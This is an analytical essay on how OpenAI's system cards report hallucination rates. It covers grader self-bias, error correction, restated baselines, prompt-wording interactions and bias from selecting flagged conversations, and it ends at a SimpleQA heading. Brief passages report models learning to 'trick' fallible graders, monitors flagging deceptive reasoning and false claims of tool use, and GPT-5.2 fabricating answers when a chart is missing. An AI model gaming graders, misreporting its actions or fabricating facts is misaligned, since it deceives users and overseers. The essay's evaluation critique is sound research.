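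If the grader had rejected half the claims in the sample, and people disagreed with it only on those, then people accepted half of the claims it rejected. If the people were right and false alarms were equally common for both models, the production rates would fall to about 2.3% for gpt-5-thinking and 6.4% for o3, and the ratio between them would stay at 2.8. OpenAI's interpretation of the disagreements therefore matters a great deal for the absolute rates, but much less for the comparison between the models.

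### When the grader is also the baseline

On LongFact and FActScore, o3 graded both its own answers and its successor's. OpenAI has understated the improvement if o3 graded its own answers too leniently, because the baseline would then look too good, and overstated it if o3 graded them too harshly.

Most research on this question points to leniency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Each model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average and by 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Judges also favored answers from their own developer's models by 1.27 positions, but that average includes their own answers, so it doesn't isolate any preference for the developer's other models.

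The scores were less consistent than the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. A judge that scores all answers strictly would produce this pattern. Because o3 gave each claim a separate verdict and didn't rank answers, the scores may be the closer parallel, and in them judges didn't consistently favor their own answers.

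Other studies are also mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher even after controlling for quality. GPT and Claude judges also favored their own model families, while Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges passing their own family's responses more often. These two studies and the one by Ansari and colleagues did not test whether a grader with web access accepts its own false claims.

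Shared error is the mechanism that best fits factual grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it accepted errors it shared. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

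In OpenAI's test, both effects would shrink the measured improvement. The o3 grader would tend to accept o3's false claims, and it would sometimes reject true claims from gpt-5-thinking when o3 lacked the relevant knowledge. If the grader missed 40% of o3's false claims and 20% of gpt-5-thinking's, and never marked a true claim as false, the true rates on biographies without browsing would be about 40% and 4.6%, a ratio of 8.7 instead of the measured 6.5.

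Web searches should weaken this effect but won't remove it. They should weaken it because Kim and colleagues' judges had only their own answers to go by. But if a misleading page led o3 to make a false claim while answering with browsing on, the same page may lead it to confirm the claim while grading. gpt-5-thinking probably also benefits from some errors it shares with o3, since both come from the same developer.

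The grader could have created the whole improvement only if it were much harsher on o3 than on gpt-5-thinking. On biographies without browsing, it would have to reject about 20 more true claims per 100 from o3, which is hard to believe. With browsing, four or five more would be enough. That is possible if o3's answers contain more obscure details that a grader can't confirm in three searches and marks false instead of unsure.

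OpenAI's training methods could also have given the new model an advantage on the test. The company says it focused on reducing hallucinations when training GPT-5, but it doesn't say how it graded answers during that training. If the training grader resembled the one in the test, gpt-5-thinking may have learned to favor claims that such a grader readily confirms. OpenAI acknowledges in the card's section on deception that models can learn to "trick" fallible graders. The smaller improvement on production prompts is consistent with this explanation, but it could also reflect the different prompts. Grading both models' answers with a second grader from another developer would help separate these explanations.

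### Correcting for grader errors

If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula works in reverse:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, correcting the observed rate of 4.5% for a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.97 gives the true rate of 2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which comes from medical screening, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the grader's two error rates by running it on a human-labeled calibration set. Their confidence intervals include the uncertainty from both this set and the test.

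In one of their examples, where the grader marks 30% of answers correct, about 200 labeled answers are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. Measuring hallucination rates of a few percent takes far more labels. If people label 200 true claims and the grader accepts 97% of them, the 95% margin of error on its specificity is about ±2.4 points, larger than the 2% rate in the example. Cutting the margin to half a point would take around 4,500 true claims.

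Developers could save labor by using one calibration set for every model, but the correction may then be wrong for some of them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of test material changes, as long as the grader's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this condition can fail badly between models. On biology questions from the academic benchmark MMLU-Pro, one grader scored 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A correction based on only one of the models could give strong but misleading evidence that the less accurate model is the more accurate one.

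Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the grader's errors separately for each model before trusting one correction for all of them. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI published a single agreement figure for its production grader, not broken down by model, and none for o3. A proper correction would require people to judge thousands of claims from each model. They would need to be more reliable than the raters whose disagreements with the grader OpenAI resolved in the grader's favor.

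## Restated rates and prompt wording in the GPT-5.2 system card

OpenAI measured gpt-5-thinking's errors on ChatGPT-style prompts twice in four months, and its two error rates changed in opposite directions. In August 2025, 4.5% of the model's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error, according to the GPT-5 system card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. When OpenAI tested the model again in December as a baseline for GPT-5.2, the claim error rate was 1.1% and the share of responses with a major error was 7.3%.

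The December results come from the charts in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the system card for GPT-5.2. Lyubimova, on the website Aigazine, reported the values with web access for three generations of OpenAI's reasoning model. A Mashable article, reposted by techboyis as *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), reported another set of values without labeling them. These are almost certainly the response-level rates without web access.

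| Model | Wrong claims, web on | Responses with a major error, web on | Responses with a major error, web off |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| gpt-5.1-thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| gpt-5.2-thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

OpenAI's own text supports several of these numbers. Its launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), reports that GPT-5.1 gave error-free answers 91.2% of the time with search and 87.3% without, so 8.8% and 12.7% of answers contained errors. The system card puts GPT-5.2's hallucination rate with browsing below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law and current events, which is consistent with 0.8% of claims. GPT-5's restated rates of 1.1% and 7.3% come only from Lyubimova's article, but they are probably right, since her figures agree with OpenAI's and Mashable's where they overlap.

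As far as OpenAI describes the settings, both tests also used the same kind of prompt, the same web access for the grader and the same definitions of the two rates.

### Why the two rates moved in opposite directions

In August, the average answer had about 7.5 claims, and every 100 answers contained about 34 wrong claims. As few as one in seven of those wrong claims may have been major errors. If the December grader had also found 7.5 claims per answer, an error rate of 1.1% would mean only about 8 wrong claims per 100 answers. But it found a major error in 7.3 of every 100 answers, so nearly every wrong claim would have to be major, and nearly all of them would have to be in separate answers.

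The claim-level rate may have fallen because the December grader divided answers into smaller claims. For example, a grader could count the sentence "The Danish physicist Niels Bohr won a Nobel Prize in 1921" as one false claim, or as four claims (his nationality, his profession, the prize and the year) of which only the year is false, since Bohr won in 1922. The error rate would be 100% in the first case and 25% in the second. If the December grader found about 31 claims per answer, a rate of 1.1% would correspond to 34 wrong claims per 100 answers, the same as in August. The claim-level rate would then have fallen fourfold without the model making fewer errors.

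Dividing answers into smaller claims doesn't explain why more responses contained a major error, so something else must have changed. The grader may have treated more errors as major or become better at finding errors, or OpenAI may have drawn harder prompts. A stricter definition of an error combined with a looser definition of "major" could produce both shifts even if the grader divided answers the same way as before.

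The choice of prompts can matter this much. gpt-5-thinking's claim-level rate in OpenAI's August chart for the public test sets, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, is less than a quarter of its rate on ChatGPT-style prompts, although the grader also differed. Conversations sampled in the autumn might differ from those sampled before August, even if both samples were representative when OpenAI drew them.

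Longer answers would raise the response-level rate but are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If errors are independent and one wrong claim in seven is major, the average answer would need about 47 claims, six times the August number, for a claim-level rate of 1.1% to produce a response-level rate of 7.3%.

An update to the model is a less likely explanation. OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, so the December version of GPT-5 may differ from the August version. But a version that made fewer errors would normally score better on both measures. For an update to lower one rate and raise the other, the model's answers would also have to be much longer, or a larger share of its errors would have to be serious.

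These possibilities matter when comparing one card with the next. From GPT-5's August figures to GPT-5.2's December figures, the claim-level rate falls by 82%, from 4.5% to 0.8%, while the response-level rate rises by about 21%, from 4.8% to 5.8%. Depending on the measure, a reader could conclude that hallucinations had nearly disappeared or that they had become more common. Within the December results, GPT-5.2 improves modestly on GPT-5 by both measures, with a claim-level rate about 27% lower and a response-level rate about 21% lower.

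### How OpenAI described the improvement

OpenAI published the GPT-5.2 card and the launch post on December 11, 2025. In the card, it described GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or "slightly better" on these prompts. In the post, it wrote that the model "hallucinates less" than GPT-5.1 and that responses with errors were 30% less common.

The descriptions differ partly because they use different baselines. In the card, OpenAI compared GPT-5.2 with its predecessors in general, but in the post it compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, which had the highest response-level rate of the three models when they could browse. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 with web access and better without it.

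The card's cautious wording could also reflect uncertainty about the small difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Lyubimova puts the number of prompts in the thousands. With 2,000 prompts, the 95% margin on that difference would be about 1.5 points if the samples were independent, as large as the difference itself. The three-point difference from GPT-5.1 would be well outside the margin. The models presumably answered the same prompts, so the true margins are probably somewhat narrower.

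Web access matters even more to the 30% figure. OpenAI noted under the claim that search was on, and an appendix to the post gives the results without it. With search, the share of answers with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, it fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a reduction of about 6%. Most of the advertised improvement therefore depends on the model's use of search results. This benefits people who have search turned on, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 knows more or is better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

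OpenAI also ran each model at its maximum reasoning effort, which was "high" for GPT-5.1 and a new level, "xhigh", for GPT-5.2. This fairly compares the best each product can do, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain if both models reasoned for equally long, or how either performs at the lower settings that many people use.

The system card and the post give the same rates for GPT-5.1 but different rates for GPT-5.2. Without web access, GPT-5.2's rate is 10.9% in the card, as Mashable reported it, and 12.0% in the post. With web access, the rates are 5.8% and 6.1%. OpenAI may have tested GPT-5.2 twice, perhaps with different reasoning settings or slightly different versions. The 1.1-point gap without web access is larger than the 0.7-point improvement over GPT-5.1 that the post reports for that setting.

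News coverage reported further figures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives a rate of 6.2% for GPT-5.2 with search. According to Slashdot's *GPT-5.2 Arrives as OpenAI Scrambles To Respond To Gemini 3's Gains*, OpenAI put the reduction from GPT-5.1 at 38%. None of the pairs of rates above gives that reduction. With web access, the card's response-level figures give a 34% reduction and its claim-level figures about 47%.

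Several of these accounts also leave out the word "major". The post refers to "responses with errors", although GPT-5.1's figures match the card's figures for major errors. Mashable called the response-level figure an "average hallucination rate", but OpenAI used "hallucination rate" in the card for the results below 1%, which are almost certainly claim-level rates. A reader could therefore see GPT-5.2's hallucination rate reported as both under 1% and 10.9% on the same day.

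### OpenAI's warnings about comparing cards

In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI repeated the warning from its August card that values for older models "may vary slightly" from those published at launch, but GPT-5's claim-level rate changed fourfold.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, used the same wording. But OpenAI also disclosed that it had a new implementation of HealthBench, a test of conversations about health, and had recomputed older models' scores. The new scores reversed the order of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 on the hard subset of HealthBench. GPT-5.2 led by 42.0 to 40.5 in the December card, while GPT-5.1 led by 41.4 to 38.9 in the April card, before any adjustment for answer length.

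By July, OpenAI had adopted a much stronger warning, which also appears in its card for GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that scores from outside its table should generally not be compared directly with the new ones. In April, OpenAI had forecast how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content after release, but by July it had changed its method so much that it considered a fair comparison with the actual rates infeasible.

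The August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), makes the warning more explicit by referring to "scores from previous System Cards". In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI kept the warning and removed "slightly" from its general note that older models' values "may vary". Later that month, it corrected the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original test.

In all three cards, the strong warning appears in the section on harmful requests. OpenAI didn't repeat it in the hallucination section of the August update, where it was needed just as much. The response-level rate there counts answers with any factual error, whereas the December rate counted only major errors, so the August figures aren't comparable with GPT-5.2's 5.8%.

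Results on harmful requests can also differ widely between versions of the same model. In the August table, 39.6% of the original GPT-5.5 Instant's responses to prompts about gore broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 20.3% for the May update and 17.3% for the June update. If a later card called its baseline only "GPT-5.5 Instant", the figure could come from any of the three versions.

Putting models in one table doesn't guarantee that OpenAI tested them all again. Between April and July, GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe responses to requests about violent crime rose from 2.1% to 6.0%, but all 24 scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in the categories that both tables cover stayed the same to three decimal places. New runs would almost certainly have changed at least a few of those scores, so OpenAI probably copied them. Copying is harmless if the test stayed the same. If the test changed, the July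 table mixes results from two versions, and a clean comparison within the card would require running the older models again.

### The missing-image test

Properly re-running the previous model removes many confounds, but the prompt's wording can still affect how large the difference between the two models looks. The clearest example in the GPT-5.2 card comes from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI removed every image and measured how often the model tried to answer anyway, when the honest response was to point out that the chart was missing.

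OpenAI reported the results separately for prompts with strict output requirements (its example is "Only output an integer") and prompts with lenient ones.

| Output requirement | GPT-5.1 answered anyway | GPT-5.2 answered anyway | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% | 54.5 |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% | 19.9 |

The output requirement made almost no difference to GPT-5.1's rate, but it added about 35 points to GPT-5.2's. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.2 prioritizing the instruction to output only an integer over reporting that the image was missing. The requirement explains only part of the increase from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 also invented answers more often than GPT-5.1 when it was free to explain the problem.

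OpenAI doesn't state whether it asked the same questions with the strict and lenient prompts. If the questions differed, one set may have been easier to answer plausibly without a chart. GPT-5.1's nearly identical rates under both prompts suggest that the two sets were about equally easy to answer this way, at least for that model.

Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. If strict wording had raised both models' rates by 35 points, the difference between them would have been the same under either wording. Here the wording affects only one model, so even when both get the same prompt, the comparison holds only for that prompt.

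The same problem affects averages over many prompts. If a fraction *s* of the prompts is strict, the expected difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 on this test is about 20 + 35*s* points. The difference would be about 23 points with 10% strict prompts and about 48 with 80%. A developer could use the same questions, grader and models in two cards and still report a difference twice as large in the second because more of its prompts required a bare number.

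Ordinary hallucination tests have the same weakness, because real ChatGPT conversations also include requests for a single word, a number or a completed table. OpenAI doesn't publish the prompts in its production set, so outsiders can't count how many allow the model to express doubt. That share could change as people use the product for different tasks, even if OpenAI sampled conversations the same way each time.

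Unlike the missing-image results, the results from real traffic favor GPT-5.2 over GPT-5.1. On a large sample of that traffic, OpenAI's monitors, which read the model's reasoning, flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2's behavior as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. That category includes fabricated facts and citations, but also conduct such as false claims about using a tool. GPT-5.2 may well fabricate less in typical conversations and more when part of the input is missing. Fabrication in response to missing input matters most to programmers who feed a model's answers directly into other software, because they often require a strict format and may have nobody checking whether a number came from a real chart.

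The effect of an instruction about uncertainty can also depend on the model. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, an instruction to make a best guess nearly closed the gap between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An instruction to admit uncertainty would probably have a larger effect on o4-mini, which rarely abstained under the plain prompt, than on GPT-5-mini, which already abstained on most questions. If o4-mini can tell even moderately well which of its answers are doubtful, a developer that added this instruction would report a smaller improvement from o4-mini to GPT-5-mini than one that used the plain question.

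## Tests built from conversations in which older models erred

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported factual errors on prompts from conversations in which users of older models had flagged a factual error. Its production tests for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had used prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. According to the launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the new model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's on the flagged prompts, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain any errors. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no hallucination section among its baseline safety tests.

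OpenAI moved the test into its system cards in April, with GPT-5.5. In May, its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a faster model that does little reasoning, added two more prompt sets. One consists of ChatGPT conversations heavy in factual content, and the other of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts that OpenAI calls "high stakes". Peters gives percentages for two of the three sets in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. In July, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family, which includes Sol, the flagship, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest model. It updated both for ChatGPT in August.

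| Month in 2026 | New model and baseline | Prompts | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4, against GPT-5.2 | User-flagged | Claims 33% less likely to be false; responses 18% less likely to contain an error |
| April | GPT-5.5, against GPT-5.4 | User-flagged | Claims "23% more likely to be factually correct"; responses with an error 3% less common |
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant, against GPT-5.3 Instant | User-flagged; high stakes | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims; 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
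| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, against GPT-5.5 | User-flagged | "Slightly fewer" errors; flagged errors repeated "significantly less often" |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna, against GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | Error rates over 60% lower on high-stakes prompts, roughly 30% lower on the other two |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, against GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | Error rates roughly 60% lower on each |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, against GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | "Substantially fewer" errors; "significantly less likely" to repeat flagged ones |

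A section on cases flagged by users also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October.

### Why claims improved by 23% and responses by only 3%

OpenAI's wording for GPT-5.5 can be literally true only if GPT-5.4 did badly on the test. If more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, a 23% increase in that share would take it above 100%. If 75% were correct, the share would rise to 92%, and false claims would fall by more than two-thirds. It would then be odd for responses with errors to fall by only 3%. OpenAI most likely meant that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be false, which is the measure it had used for GPT-5.4.

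That still leaves a large gap between the two rates, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more factual claims per response. Suppose GPT-5.4 makes 10 claims per answer and 5% of them are false, so that 100 answers contain 50 false claims. If GPT-5.5's rate is 23% lower, at 3.85%, and it makes 12.6 claims per answer, 100 answers contain 48.5 false claims, or 3% fewer. About 26% more claims per answer would therefore explain the whole gap, provided both models spread their errors across answers in the same way.

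In this example, GPT-5.5 also gives about 1,210 true claims in 100 answers, compared with GPT-5.4's 950. This makes it clearly better for someone who wants as much correct information as possible, but almost no better for someone who needs an answer with no errors.

The gap could also arise because a response with several errors counts only once. On hard prompts, a model can make a quarter fewer false claims and still make at least one in most answers. But assuming errors are independent, this alone could explain the gap only if about 98% of GPT-5.4's answers contained an error, so the extra claims probably explain most of it.

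Answer length can also change with the test set-up. In the March card, GPT-5.4's answers on HealthBench, the test of health conversations, were on average 24% longer than GPT-5.2's. In the April card, after OpenAI had updated its implementation of the test, they were 14% shorter. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens (units of generated text). If the visible answers have also become shorter, that alone would lower the response-level rate.

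### How choosing past failures favors the new model

Suppose two models each get 20 of the same 100 questions wrong, and their errors are independent. A developer keeps only the 20 questions that the old model got wrong. The old model's error rate on these is 100%. The new model gets about four of them wrong, or 20%, because its errors are independent of the old model's. The developer could report an 80% reduction in errors, although the two models are equally reliable on the full set. If the developer had kept the new model's 20 failures instead, the new model would appear to make about five times as many errors as the old one.

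The apparent reduction in errors depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. If the new model repeats half of the old one's errors, the apparent reduction is 50%. If it repeats all of them, both models get every question wrong and the test shows no reduction. Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, so the overlap between two OpenAI models is probably well above chance.

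Re-running the old model removes part of the bias. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the old model would get some of the flagged questions right on a second attempt. Suppose it always fails on 10 of the 100 questions and has a one-in-nine chance of failing on each of the other 90, which again makes 20 errors on average. If it were re-run on the 20 questions it failed, it would get about 11 wrong: the ten it always fails and one of the others. Its error rate would be 56% instead of 100%. The equally good new model, which has different weak spots, would still fail on about four, so the apparent reduction in errors would shrink from 80% to 64%.

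The remaining 64% comes from the old model's lasting weaknesses, which are overrepresented in the test because they led to the flagged errors. OpenAI says it tests the latest versions of older models, so it has probably re-run its baselines on the flagged conversations. That would remove the effect of bad luck, but the old model's weaknesses would still be overrepresented.

The test's bias also depends on which model users were talking to when they flagged an error, and OpenAI says only that they were users of its "prior models". If the flagged conversations were with GPT-5.2, the test was biased against GPT-5.2 in March but treated GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 more evenly in April. If OpenAI had added conversations with GPT-5.4 by then, the bias would have shifted to GPT-5.4. If all the conversations were with a still older model, the test would be hardest on whichever model most resembles it. The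 smaller gains in April are consistent with flags mostly from conversations with GPT-5.2 or earlier models, but equally consistent with a smaller real improvement.

If choosing conversations in which the baseline erred inflated the new model's advantage, that advantage should be larger on the flagged conversations than on the other two prompt sets. In August, OpenAI reported that Luna's reduction in hallucinations was about the same on flagged conversations as on factuality-heavy ones, and that Sol's was about the same on all three sets. In May, GPT-5.5 Instant's reduction was smaller on flagged conversations than on high-stakes prompts. The flags therefore seem to have added little bias to these comparisons. This check is imperfect because OpenAI chose all three sets to show where models are most likely to hallucinate, and past failures may also have guided its choice of the other two.

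Relying on users' flags also limits which errors the test covers. People flag mistakes they notice, often on subjects they already know something about. The set probably contains few questions where the user could not tell that the answer was wrong, and false answers are most likely to do harm in those cases.

Results on ordinary prompts can show the opposite. In the April card, OpenAI also reported signs that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 on prompts representative of ChatGPT use. It suspected that its process for removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other. OpenAI also removes these details from the flagged conversations, so the same problem could affect the test built from them.

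### Whether a model repeats the flagged error

In July, OpenAI also began measuring whether the new model repeats the specific error that the user had flagged. OpenAI can then check directly whether it has fixed the problem behind a complaint. Grading should also be easier, because the grader looks for one known error instead of dividing a whole answer into claims.

But a model can avoid repeating an error by leaving the fact out or making a different mistake. Suppose the older model errs in 70 of 100 answers and repeats the flagged error in 40 of them, while the newer one errs in 66 and repeats it in 20. The repeat rate has halved, but the number of answers with only other errors has risen from 30 to 46. In the July results, GPT-5.6 Sol similarly repeated flagged errors much less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall.

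Selection affects the repeat rate even more than the ordinary error rate, because the model that users flagged made each flagged error at least once. An equally good model with independent errors would fail on 20% of the questions, as before, but if each question had five equally likely wrong answers, it would repeat the flagged error on only 4%.

Training could also lower the repeat rate. If a developer trains a model on corrected versions of flagged conversations, the model may learn those facts without becoming more reliable about anything else. In the hallucination sections of its cards, OpenAI doesn't say whether it keeps the flagged conversations out of training. It has been more open about other tests, disclosing in the GPT-5.4 card that its tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, came from the same data as the training examples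 and so couldn't show how the model handles new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, half of the prompts in a test of harmful requests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Splitting the flagged conversations similarly, with some kept out of training, would show how much of the improvement extends to errors the model hasn't trained on.

### A sensitive signal, but of what?

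In both the May and August cards, OpenAI describes the prompt sets as "a sensitive research signal over time" rather than a measure of the average user's experience. In September, it added that it expects absolute error rates on flagged conversations to be much higher than in actual use.

Hard prompts have a statistical advantage because they let a developer detect the same relative improvement with far fewer responses. On the ordinary prompts in the December card, about 6% of GPT-5.2's responses with web access contained a major error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 4.5%, a developer would need about 3,500 responses from each model, if the samples are independent. Detecting the same relative fall from 40% to 30% would take only about 350. Needing a tenth as many responses matters when people must flag the prompts and a grader with web access must check every answer.

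This defence covers the absolute rates but not the percentage reductions, which are the figures OpenAI advertises and journalists repeat. In the example with 20 selected questions, a warning that 100% isn't the old model's usual error rate would be accurate, but it wouldn't correct the 80% reduction, which is just as much a product of the selection.

OpenAI makes this point about another test in the Astra card. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of the jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI says "this is expected" because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. It does not say this about the hallucination results two sections later. The bias is probably larger for jailbreaks, since an automated attacker keeps searching until it finds a weakness, while a ChatGPT user runs into an error without looking for one. But the same reasoning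 applies to both tests, and to SimpleQA, whose writers collected questions adversarially against GPT-4.

### Reasoning effort and changing baselines

OpenAI also changed how long the models reason before answering. For its GPT-5.2 comparison, it ran each model at maximum reasoning effort. In the July card, it plotted results across a range of effort levels instead of reporting a single score. In August, it ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available in ChatGPT, to reflect "the vast majority of usage". It presumably ran the hallucination tests at those settings too.

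Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was "particularly pronounced" at very low latency and reasoning settings, so the size of an improvement depends on the setting. Suppose an error rate falls from 50% to 30% when both models reason briefly, and from 30% to 27% when both reason at length. The developer could truthfully report a reduction of 40% or 10%. The first figure would matter more to most ChatGPT users, and the second to people who pay for long reasoning. Giving both models the same effort doesn't settle which figure to report. A label such as "high" may also mean different amounts of reasoning in different generations.

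A change of baseline can have a similar effect. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. In August, a model also called GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% below those of GPT-5.5 Instant. These results are compatible because OpenAI had updated Sol in between, and GPT-5.5 Instant is a separate model that runs at low reasoning effort. A reader who remembered only the names "GPT-5.5" and "Sol" could easily conclude that a small improvement had become a large one within a month.

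The most widely quoted hallucination figure for Astra probably comes from a different kind of test. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. OpenAI placed this benchmark under alignment, and elsewhere in the post it describes a "capability-hallucination" test of misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities. OpenAI says Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate claims on a test of this kind, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. Wrongly claiming to be able to send an email is a different kind of mistake from giving the wrong date for a battle, but The Next Web (2026) reported the two scores simply as a fall in Astra's "hallucination rate".

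The published rates changed twice by the evening after launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that the rates changed to 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol on launch day, then returned to 4.2% and 12.2% by the next evening. Astra's rate was 79% lower than Sol's in the first pair and 66% lower in the second. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run. A few points is as large as Astra's entire rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about this benchmark and omits even the number of test items. According to the post, scores are "the maximum at any effort", so the two models may have reached their published rates at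 different effort levels.

### Why the reductions can't be multiplied into a trend

It is tempting to join the results into a longer trend. GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and GPT-5.5's were apparently 23% less likely to be false than GPT-5.4's. Since 0.67 × 0.77 is 0.52, GPT-5.5's claims would seem to be about half as likely to be false as GPT-5.2's. The full calculation is:

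(GPT-5.4's rate in March / GPT-5.2's rate in March) × (GPT-5.5's rate in April / GPT-5.4's rate in April)

This gives the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 only if GPT-5.4's March and April rates are equal. They may differ if OpenAI changed the conversations, the grader or the reasoning effort in between. For example, a new batch of conversations flagged by GPT-5.4's own users would raise its April rate and make GPT-5.5's improvement look larger.

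OpenAI reported 30% fewer responses with errors for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, then 18% fewer for GPT-5.4 and 3% fewer for GPT-5.5. Multiplying these results would give a 44% reduction since GPT-5.1, but that figure doesn't describe any test OpenAI ran, because the first result covers major errors on ordinary prompts and the other two cover any error on flagged prompts. The Instant results can't supply the missing comparisons either. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant because it never released a GPT-5.4 Instant, and in August it compared Sol with an Instant model.

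Selection can produce an apparent decline over several generations even when no model improves. Suppose a developer releases four equally good models, each with its own weak spots, and builds each new test from the latest model's failures. Even if the developer re-runs the predecessor on each new test, the card for each later model would show a 64% reduction, as in the earlier example. Compounding the three reductions gives an apparent fall of 95%. If the developer had kept the first test throughout, the second model would still have appeared 64% better than the first, but the third and fourth would have shown no further gain.

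## SimpleQA, its corrected version and leaked answers

A developer could avoid these shifting baselines by using the same test for every generation. SimpleQA comes closest to such a test, and Google and other developers have reported results on it too. But in 2025 Google researchers published a corrected version with fewer questions and different grading rules, so what looks like a single series of scores can mix results from the two versions. Both versions are public, so a newer model may have learned some answers from the test itself.

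### How OpenAI wrote and checked the questions

OpenAI hired AI trainers to write each question, with an answer and a link to a supporting page. The trainer then looked at answers from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. All four models were versions of GPT-4 until near the end, when Wei and colleagues replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in some easier questions. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed. The answers had to be facts that don't change and were known by the end of 2023.

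This selection could have produced a test that was hard only for OpenAI's models. Wei and colleagues checked for this by testing Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of the questions right, fewer than GPT-4o, so the questions are hard for other models too. The check can't rule out a smaller bias against the GPT-4 models whose answers the trainers saw.

To estimate how many reference answers were faulty, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Of those, 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the trainer's. The other 28 were due to problems in the benchmark, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagree. One question had two right answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Wei and colleagues therefore put the benchmark's error rate at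 about 3%.

Faulty questions, like a grader's false alarms, matter more as models improve. Suppose a model's real errors fall from 5% of questions to 2%, and faulty questions add three points to both figures. The published rate then falls from 8% to 5%, a 38% reduction, although real errors fell by 60%. The best models are now close to this range. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own benchmark tests, lists a top score of 94% on the corrected version.

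### What changed in SimpleQA Verified

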